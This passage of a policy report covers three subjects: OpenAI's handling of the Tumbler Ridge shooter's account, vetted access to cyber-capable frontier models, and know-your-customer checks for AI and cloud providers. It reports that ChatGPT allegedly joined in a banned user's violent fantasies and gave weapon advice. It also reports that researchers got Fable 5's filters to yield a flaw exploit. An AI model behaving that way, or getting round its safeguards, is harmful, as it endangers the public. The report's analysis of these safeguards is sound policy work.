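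Details about suspects would help most against somebody who moves between providers, but they also carry the most risk. If companies exchanged alerts from the first classifier in the example above, they would circulate the names of about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one. Waiting until human reviewers have finished would reduce this to a handful, but one company's mistaken ban could still shut a person out of every other company. A fair system would need an appeals process, a way to withdraw a mistaken warning from every company that received it, and identity checks to give some confidence that the name on the account is real.

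### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the secondary school, and finally herself. Twenty-seven others were hurt.

OpenAI had banned the Canadian school shooter from ChatGPT eight months before the attack. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company's abuse detection had identified her account for "furtherance of violent activities". Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees then reviewed what she had written. The employees debated whether to tell the police, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that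 company leaders decided against it because the case didn't meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

OpenAI applied separate tests for banning the user and for reporting her to the police. It banned her for using ChatGPT to further violence, which was enough to break its rules. To report her, it also wanted signs of a real attack coming soon. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had not identified planning for such an attack from what it could see in June 2025.

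The parties dispute who decided not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the allegation about that department's head "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. No court has decided the question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

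The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a later Mother Jones investigation, which alleges that in the months before the shooting the chatbot joined in her violent fantasies and gave her practical advice about weapon accessories. If so, the model's training to refuse failed too, and the automated detection that had worked in June either missed the new conversations or led to no action.

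After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the RCMP with what it knew. The local radio site SeekYourSounds reports, citing the provincial government, that OpenAI attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account. A day later, it asked them for a contact at the RCMP.

### Would a report have prevented the shooting?

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

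A report from OpenAI would have reached police who already had reason to worry about her. They had come to the house several times because of her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and doctors had more than once admitted her to hospital under the province's mental health law. Officers had also taken guns from the home at some point in the previous two years.

The attacker may also have had no definite plan in June, and an officer who visited then might have found a troubled teenager who had not chosen a date or target. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025, and that in January she asked whether he would report her if she chose her old school instead of a shopping mall. They also say he tried to talk her out of it but never called the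 police.

The best reason to think a report would have mattered is that the police returned the guns to their lawful owner, who had asked for them back. According to a relative, this happened about a month before the shooting. A warning from OpenAI would by then have been on file for half a year, and whoever made the decision might have refused to return them. Whether a refusal would have saved anyone depends on which guns she used. The police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon, but a court filing in November alleges that they had seized and returned it.

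So the evidence supports "could have prevented", but not "would have". A report can be useful without leading to an arrest, because it adds to what the police, doctors and family already know. OpenAI's staff had only the conversations, and couldn't have known about the hospital stays or the guns in the house unless she mentioned them.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. Under the new criteria, she added, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

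She dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. If so, it doesn't seem to have applied the looser criteria to people it had already banned. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) adds that Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing would join the review of high-risk cases, but Engadget couldn't establish whether OpenAI had agreed to reassess the earlier messages.

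British Columbia has gone further than the federal government. Its attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

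The main federal response is Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and was still before a parliamentary committee in early December. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the commission would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the RCMP. Chatbot companies would also have to give the commission their criteria for notifying the RCMP, if they have any. Neither provision would oblige a company to report a particular user. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill to the committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and has said he is open to changing it.

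### When should a provider report a user?

The case for reporting is strongest for people whom punishment doesn't deter, because the only way to stop them is to find out in time. If they are planning alone, the provider may be the only one who knows. If it bans them without reporting them, they can carry on elsewhere, where the provider can no longer see what they do.

But people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some of the violent things they say don't reflect any intent to act. A teenager with frightening thoughts may be better off discussing them with a chatbot that suggests a helpline than keeping quiet for fear of the police. A mistaken police visit can also do harm. OpenAI gave the distress of having officers turn up at home as a reason for caution, and the harm can be worse for someone already in crisis.

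Bill C-34 also faces a constitutional objection, because police normally need a judge's permission to read private messages. An opinion piece, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that companies will take the bill as encouragement to hand over sensitive conversations, so police will get without a warrant what they would otherwise have to justify in court. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among those the bill may affect. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports a related worry from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association that platforms anxious to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful speech.

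The warrant objection is strong against routine disclosure but weaker in an emergency. OpenAI (2026) tells governments that it will disclose user data without legal process if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Few people would want a company to wait for a court order while a shooting was under way. Most of the disagreement is about cases like the one in June 2025, where the danger is serious but not obviously imminent.

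In those cases "imminent" is a poor test, because the provider would have to know a date that the attacker may not have chosen or may never mention to a chatbot. A better test would be whether the person seems to intend to harm real people and to have, or be seeking, the means to do it. That would catch more attackers early, but it would also flag more harmless people. If a company reported everyone with at least a 1 in 20 chance of carrying out an attack, about 19 in 20 of those who only just met the threshold would be harmless. That may be acceptable if the police start by sending a trained officer and a mental health worker to talk to the person, but not if they start with an armed raid. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the local police would respond, which a company in San Francisco knows very little about.

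The police also have limited time. A legal duty to report every violent remark would protect companies from lawsuits but make serious cases harder to find among the false alerts. Companies would report too much because they would be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) accepts that a report would have been better than a ban alone in this case, but thinks the law should start by making companies disclose their policies and how they apply them. He notes that a minister had to summon executives to a meeting to find out what OpenAI's policies were. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, goes further and regards Tumbler Ridge as a reason to require companies to report violent threats. He told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them.

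Companies' written safety commitments currently leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken largely from other dangerous industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. The policies cover catastrophic risks, not threats by individual users, but a test for such threats like "credible and imminent" leaves the company just as much discretion.

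Disclosure should at least include numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records that the company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. It also counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests. It gives no figure for the users OpenAI reported to the police as potentially violent. Without that figure and some record of what the police found when they followed up, nobody outside the company can tell whether its new reporting threshold is too high or too low.

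## How do providers decide who may use their strongest models?

A request to find security flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainers or from an attacker. A filter based only on the request has to allow both or block both. Under vetted access, the provider also checks who the customer is and what work they do, and it blocks fewer requests from the customers it approves.

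Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which differ only in their filters, are the clearest example of access that depends on approval. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive hacking tests, at least when nobody tried to bypass them. Approved users of Mythos 5 worked without the hacking filters.

The public version therefore has the dangerous abilities too, and only the filters keep people from using them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, scores 67.6% on a hacking test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7%. Approved customers mostly gain the removal of filters rather than a more capable model.

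### From fifty chosen organisations to an application form

Anthropic began by restricting a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it believed the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it didn't plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead let eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which is code that anyone may inspect and reuse. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use between them.

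Attackers and defenders would both want such a model. Early on, for example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria assess an organisation's need for the model and its ability to protect it, but provide little information about the people who work there.

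The US government then became involved in deciding who got access. After forcing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for part of June, it let Mythos 5 return first to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), while Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait.

Since October, people who work in security have been able to apply for access themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The table is based on Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

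| Tier | Who may have it | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks and analysing malicious software |
| Red Team | Organisations only | The same, plus authorised mock attacks |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | The widest range, with the fewest restrictions |

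An organisation has to give Anthropic its legal name, address and business registration number, and describe its security work. Members of the Defense tier must log in with a password and a second check, and replace their API keys, the codes that let their software use the account, at least every seven days. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier, which the existing Glasswing partners are joining.

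Approval doesn't remove every limit. Cycode, a security company in the programme, says Anthropic still blocks work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), members also accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. They must let Anthropic retain their data, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

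Some members who already had contracts under which Anthropic keeps no data are an exception. They can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that runs its monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Until then, Anthropic keeps no data from some of the customers who have the fewest filters.

### OpenAI's programme, and access for biologists

OpenAI calls its equivalent programme Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, cites a TechCrunch article of 30 April about OpenAI restricting a model called Cyber after OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. By June the programme had two levels, one for GPT-5.5 with trusted access and one for a separate GPT-5.5 Cyber. Both individuals and companies can join. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's programme after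 enrolling in OpenAI's and calls the two similar.

OpenAI's change of course could mean that it came to see the danger, or that it noticed how well exclusivity sells. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, finds believers in both explanations inside the companies as far back as 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. (RUSI is a British defence research institute.)

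Access for biologists has opened more slowly. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme set up with the US government. Fable continued to block professional biology questions from everyone else. R&D World described the programme at the time of Mythos 5.1 as invitation-only and limited to selected American organisations. By November, researchers could apply to join.

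Early access lets vetted security teams find flaws before attackers do and repair them. Vetted biologists may use it to find new drugs, but they can't repair the human body's weakness to a virus in the months before other people get a similar model. Giving biologists access therefore mainly improves medicine, which is a good reason to grant it but provides little protection against the misuse that the filters are there to prevent.

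### Would vetting keep out a dangerous individual?

Someone with a grudge and no relevant career would find it hard to get approval, because they would have no security team, no software to maintain and no record of reporting flaws. Faking these credentials takes time and leaves evidence.

Providers can learn a good deal about an applicant's skill from their employer and past work, but not much about their intentions. The hacker arrested in Seoul had spent three years at a security company carrying out mock attacks on its clients. If the Red Team tier had existed then, his employer could plausibly have qualified, and he was the kind of employee who would have used it. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, which a biology programme would have good reason to approve.

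Approved organisations also give access to people the provider has never vetted. In April 2026, the month Mythos Preview launched, news reports described unauthorised use of the model through a contractor, even though only about 50 organisations had access at the time. A large company's suppliers may be less careful than the company itself, and their staff may change without the provider knowing.

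Attackers can also steal an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen credentials, which are hard to detect unless someone watches for abnormal behaviour. Replacing access keys every week limits how long a stolen key works, but it doesn't prevent misuse by an employee or contractor who is entitled to the new one.

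These problems grow with the programme. Suppose that 200 organisations each give access to 20 people, and that one person in 10,000 would misuse it. The chance that the programme includes at least one such person is about 33%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 members each gave access to only five people, about 100 of those people would misuse it at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider that widens access has to rely less on the initial check and more on monitoring what approved people do.

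### Giving out results instead of access

A provider can also give customers a model's findings without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly. Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

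This would stop most amateurs, who need the attack itself, not just a description of the flaw. It would be less effective against experts, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program could help them attack it. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on whether customers can submit code they don't own.

### Keeping a discovery secret

In December 2026 the two companies went further and withheld a discovery from everyone except governments. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses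 don't affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July, no system in use depended on that scheme, but the December weaknesses affect methods that people rely on. Replacing a cryptographic method can mean changing every program and device that uses it, which takes far longer than repairing one program. A published attack method would also directly help an individual attacker, who would not need an account that a provider could close.

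Secrecy also has drawbacks. Companies that don't know which methods are weak can't decide what to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is. A government that learns of a weakness early may also be tempted to use it for spying. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, so the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' word for that, but the agency learned of it from an American briefing.

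The secret is also unlikely to last. Two companies reached results of this kind separately, which suggests that a third could. Other researchers also know from the announcement that there is something to find.

### How long does a head start last?

The main argument for vetting is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The time they have depends on when unvetted people get such a model. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, between early December 2026 and early June 2027, and that they might release them without safeguards. By that forecast, a partner admitted in April 2026 would have 8 to 14 months to prepare, while a small security team that couldn't apply until October would have 2 to 8.

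The advantage could also end early if somebody stole the weights or found a reliable way past Fable's filters. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide a way of exploiting one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic replied that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos, and released a new classifier that it said blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The episode still suggests that people can get some of what vetted users get from the public version.

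Whether the time is long enough depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws they find. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed. Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a month, and a model immediately finds 1,000 in the team's code. After eight months, 200 remain. If a better model finds 2,000 instead, 1,200 remain. The team gets little benefit from the better model unless it can hire more people, automate repairs or identify the most dangerous flaws and fix those first.

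Anthropic has acknowledged the difficulty, even though it has an interest in presenting Glasswing as a success. In October, six months after Glasswing began, it announced a new programme for power grids, water systems and open-source software, and wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

Giving defenders early access to the strongest models also does little against attackers who can manage with weaker ones. The person who broke into South Korean banks mostly used a weaker model that anyone could get. Hurel worries that attention to the strongest models distracts organisations from basic measures, such as proper login checks and resistance to phishing. In the cases of lone hackers known so far, those measures would probably have prevented more thefts than access to Mythos would have.

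### Who is left out?

About 200 organisations had access in June, when Anthropic was predicting that hundreds of thousands would need it. Even if only 200,000 did, the programme had reached one in a thousand. The first partners were mostly large technology companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. Starting with them makes sense because one repair to a widely used program protects all its users, but such a repair doesn't help a small bank or hospital with a mistake in its own website.

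Anthropic has tried to reach some of the others by offering open-source projects free scans and setting aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them. These measures help volunteers who maintain shared code more than they help small businesses that only use it.

The same is true of poorer countries. The Free Press Journal names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that joined Glasswing in June. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Apart from India, these are rich countries and their alliances. Software flaws are just as dangerous in poorer countries, which have fewer people to repair them.

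Exclusion may also weaken control over individuals. Hurel argues that the June suspension showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, which encourages governments to build their own or adopt open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. If American vetting pushes more of the world towards downloadable models, more people will have strong models that no provider can monitor. The size of this effect is uncertain because governments also choose open-weight models for their price and adaptability.

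### Who decides, and can anyone check?

A security company with early access to Mythos has a commercial advantage over one without it, and Hurel notes that being named a trusted partner may itself bring in business. The provider's choice of partners therefore influences competition in other industries, even if it chooses honestly. Several of Glasswing's first partners also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that need was the only criterion.

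Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions without being accountable to voters. Handing the choice to the government wouldn't necessarily meet that objection. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration hasn't published its own framework for frontier models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers or even who may read it. Hurel worries that a government can press each company separately to change whom it serves. A company that depends on the government's goodwill can't easily refuse, but a published standard shared by the whole industry would give it grounds to do so.

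The terms of access have sometimes been secret too. Glasswing's first agreements included confidentiality clauses, which Anthropic said the partners had requested. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked the company to reconsider them, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that in May Anthropic began allowing partners to share information about threats with outsiders. Confidentiality makes sense while a flaw is unfixed, because a warning can also reach attackers, but early access protects few people if partners can't warn others.

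Hurel, who wrote while the June suspension was still in force, wants companies to publish the criteria for each tier and give rejected applicants some recourse. Anthropic's October tiers partly do this, since a small company can now see whether it may apply and which documents it needs. Published criteria may help an impostor prepare a false application, but a check on a company's registration and staff should still work when the applicant expects it. Admission to the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions, still depends on a joint decision by Anthropic and the US government.

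Outsiders would also need to know what happens after approval. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that if companies or governments were using restricted models for something harmful, "we wouldn't know". Researchers can test Fable's filters themselves, but they have no similar way to test how well an approved organisation controls its staff.

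## What can know-your-customer checks achieve, and where do they fail?

Vetted access covers a small group of customers who want fewer filters. Most people use ordinary accounts, and providers have usually asked them only for an email address or phone number and, on paid plans, a payment card. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would apply some scrutiny to them too. The idea comes from banking, where banks must by law identify their customers, judge how risky they are and keep monitoring what they do.

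### How banks know their customers

Congress made American banks set up customer identification programmes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) says banks must also assess each customer's risk, look harder at the riskier ones, find out who really owns or controls a company, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

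Suppose a woman opens a bank account for a café. The bank checks her passport and the company's registration, and expects deposits of about $2,000 a day. If deposits rise to $9,000 a day, the bank asks her why. If her answer doesn't make sense, the bank sends a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The law forbids the bank from telling her about the report.

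An AI company could follow the same steps:

| Step | At a bank | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Match the customer to an official document and find out who controls a company | The same |
| Risk assessment | Look at the customer's business, country and source of money | Look at the customer's work, and which model they want and why |
| Monitoring | Compare payments with the business the customer described | Compare requests with the work the customer described |
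| Reporting | Send suspicious activity reports to a government agency | Tell the police, or a new agency |

AI companies already monitor requests, and OpenAI reports some users to the police. But the companies have done much less to identify and assess their customers, which makes the monitoring less useful. For example, a provider that knows only a customer's email address can't tell whether a request for ways into a hospital's network comes from the hospital's security contractor or from someone with no professional reason to ask.

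AI has no counterpart to FinCEN, the US agency that collects suspicious activity reports from financial firms, and a new agency might struggle with the volume of reports. These firms filed about 4.6 million in 2023. Egan and Heim put FinCEN's budgeted staff for 2024 at 350, or about 13,000 reports per employee. Many of the reports are probably useful only later, when police who already have a suspect search for that person's name.

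A reporting duty also achieves little unless somebody enforces it. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, and some split large deposits into amounts just below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### Checks on people who rent chips

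KYC checks could be carried out by the company that rents out computing power or by the company that runs the model. Egan and Heim proposed them for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, because they wanted the US government to know who was training frontier models. Cloud companies already measure each customer's computing use for billing. Under the proposal, a customer whose use approached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, would have to name its directors, give its owners' home addresses and identity numbers, and explain the project. The cloud company would check the names against government lists, report high-risk customers and watch for unexpected changes in use.

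The high threshold keeps the scheme cheap. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would qualify, and the cloud company wouldn't need to see their code or data. But the threshold would also exclude almost all individuals. Renting eight chips for a month to run a downloaded model, at $3 an hour per chip, costs about $17,000, or roughly a three-thousandth of the cost of training GPT-4. Egan and Heim acknowledge that malicious people can use smaller models that the scheme wouldn't cover, and they leave the running of finished models to other policies.

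A much lower threshold would catch the person with eight chips, but also many small businesses and university laboratories. The cloud company still wouldn't know what the customer was asking the model. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 follow-up by Heim, Egan and others, argues that cloud companies can work out how much computing a job has used, and whether the customer is training a model or running one, mostly from information they already have. That doesn't let them distinguish a novelist asking about poison from someone who plans to use it, and some cloud services are designed so that the company can't see a customer's data.

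In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader scheme. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials and however little computing they used. The companies would record each customer's name, address, phone number and source of payment, along with the IP address and time of each visit. They would keep the identity records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks, and an American supplier that knew a reseller hadn't fixed its failings would have 30 days to drop it. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that hackers could misuse.

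These checks could apply to individuals, but only foreign ones. The rule treats anyone in the United States as American, so a cloud company would have no duty to verify an attacker living there. It covers only services on which customers run software they choose, so a chatbot subscription appears to fall outside it. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that the duty to report training also affects companies that offer AI models through an API, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and would benefit from a broad reading.

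The technology industry mostly disliked the proposal. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* summarises complaints about cost and a warning that honest developers would move to foreign cloud companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would stop skilled attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that got into American networks with valid accounts. This objection is weaker for a lone amateur, who is more likely to make a mistake when setting up a false account.

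In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected a final version of the proposal by the end of that year, but the department doesn't appear to have issued one. The rule was based on two executive orders, and the government has since repealed the one on AI (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel" in May, when Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

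In November 2026 the department did adopt a rule on renting chips, but for a different purpose. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop customers using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Since 2009 the bureau had held that its export rules didn't cover cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

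Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more computing than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A person who rents eight chips is therefore unaffected by the rule and faces only the checks that the cloud company chooses to make.

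### Checks on people who use hosted models

Model providers have gone further without a general legal duty. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that OpenAI introduced identity checks for developers in April 2025. To use its advanced models through the API, an organisation must submit someone's physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation in 90 days. OpenAI says the checks are meant to prevent unsafe use while keeping the models available to most developers.

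ChatGPT's main check concerns age. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether a user is a minor from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when the user is active. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with an identity document, a live selfie or both. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult. This protects privacy, but it gives OpenAI no name to pass to the police. In June 2026, ChatGPT users also reported a new request for an identity document and a live video of their face. Wallstreetcn interpreted this as a sign that OpenAI was extending checks from flagged users to the general public.

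Anthropic introduced similar checks in 2026. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask for identification when somebody tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks of its platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user has to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't store copies. Persona must delete them within a time limit that Anthropic sets but doesn't state on the page.

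It isn't clear how many people Anthropic asks for government ID. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesman as saying that the policy, which took effect on 8 July, applies to a small subset of users, namely those whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and that the check lets them appeal. The help page is worded more broadly, and Wallstreetcn quotes Anthropic as expecting to ask more often as agents take on more complex tasks.

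If the spokesman's account is right, Anthropic monitors all its users and asks only the few who look suspicious to identify themselves, whereas a bank identifies every customer before monitoring them. Anthropic's approach spares millions of harmless people from handing over a passport. But a suspicious user can refuse and leave, and Anthropic then learns nothing more about who they are.

### A verified name doesn't reveal a plan

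The man who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas was a serving soldier. He could have passed any identity check ChatGPT might have required, and neither his name nor his occupation would have suggested that he was planning an explosion.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best against people the authorities already know about. An AI company can check new customers against a sanctions list, as banks do. But most individuals who might attack somebody aren't on any such list, and first offenders have no earlier convictions for a check to find.

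Providers could refuse people with a criminal record, but this would be unfair and ineffective. Suppose that 100 million customers include ten who will attempt a serious attack this year, and that three of the ten have a conviction for violence or computer crime, as do 1% of the harmless customers. A provider that refused everyone with such a conviction would exclude three attackers and about a million harmless people, and still serve the other seven attackers.

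A customer's occupation is more informative than their record because it gives the provider something to compare with their requests. AI companies have copied this part of banking practice least for ordinary accounts. Doing so would intrude on privacy, since the provider would have to ask millions of people what they do for a living. Some people also have good reasons to ask about things unrelated to their work.

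### Borrowed, stolen and foreign documents

An identity check links a person to an account only at the time of the check. The owner may later lend the account to a friend or have it stolen. Anthropic has seen attempted misuse involving stolen credentials, where an earlier identity check would have led investigators to the victim of the theft.

Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, because the thief's face has to match the photograph. But AI makes it easier to fake faces and documents, so this protection may weaken as models improve.

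Owners can also hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim note that these companies have caused FinCEN difficulty even though banks must look for the people behind them. Tan expects the same problem with cloud customers, who may also disguise their location or divide a large job among several data centres. He adds that cloud companies would have to do most of the customer vetting because the export-control bureau is already stretched.

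Foreign documents are harder to verify. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, and their designs, security features and issuing standards vary widely. If the provider can't check the issuing government's records, it may have to rely on the photograph of the document. Even a perfect examination won't reveal that a corrupt official issued a genuine document in a false name.

Most modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A phone can read the chip and confirm that nobody has altered the data, without contacting that government. This is much stronger evidence than a photograph, but many people don't own a passport. Driving licences are more common in some countries but generally don't establish citizenship. In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality.

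### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

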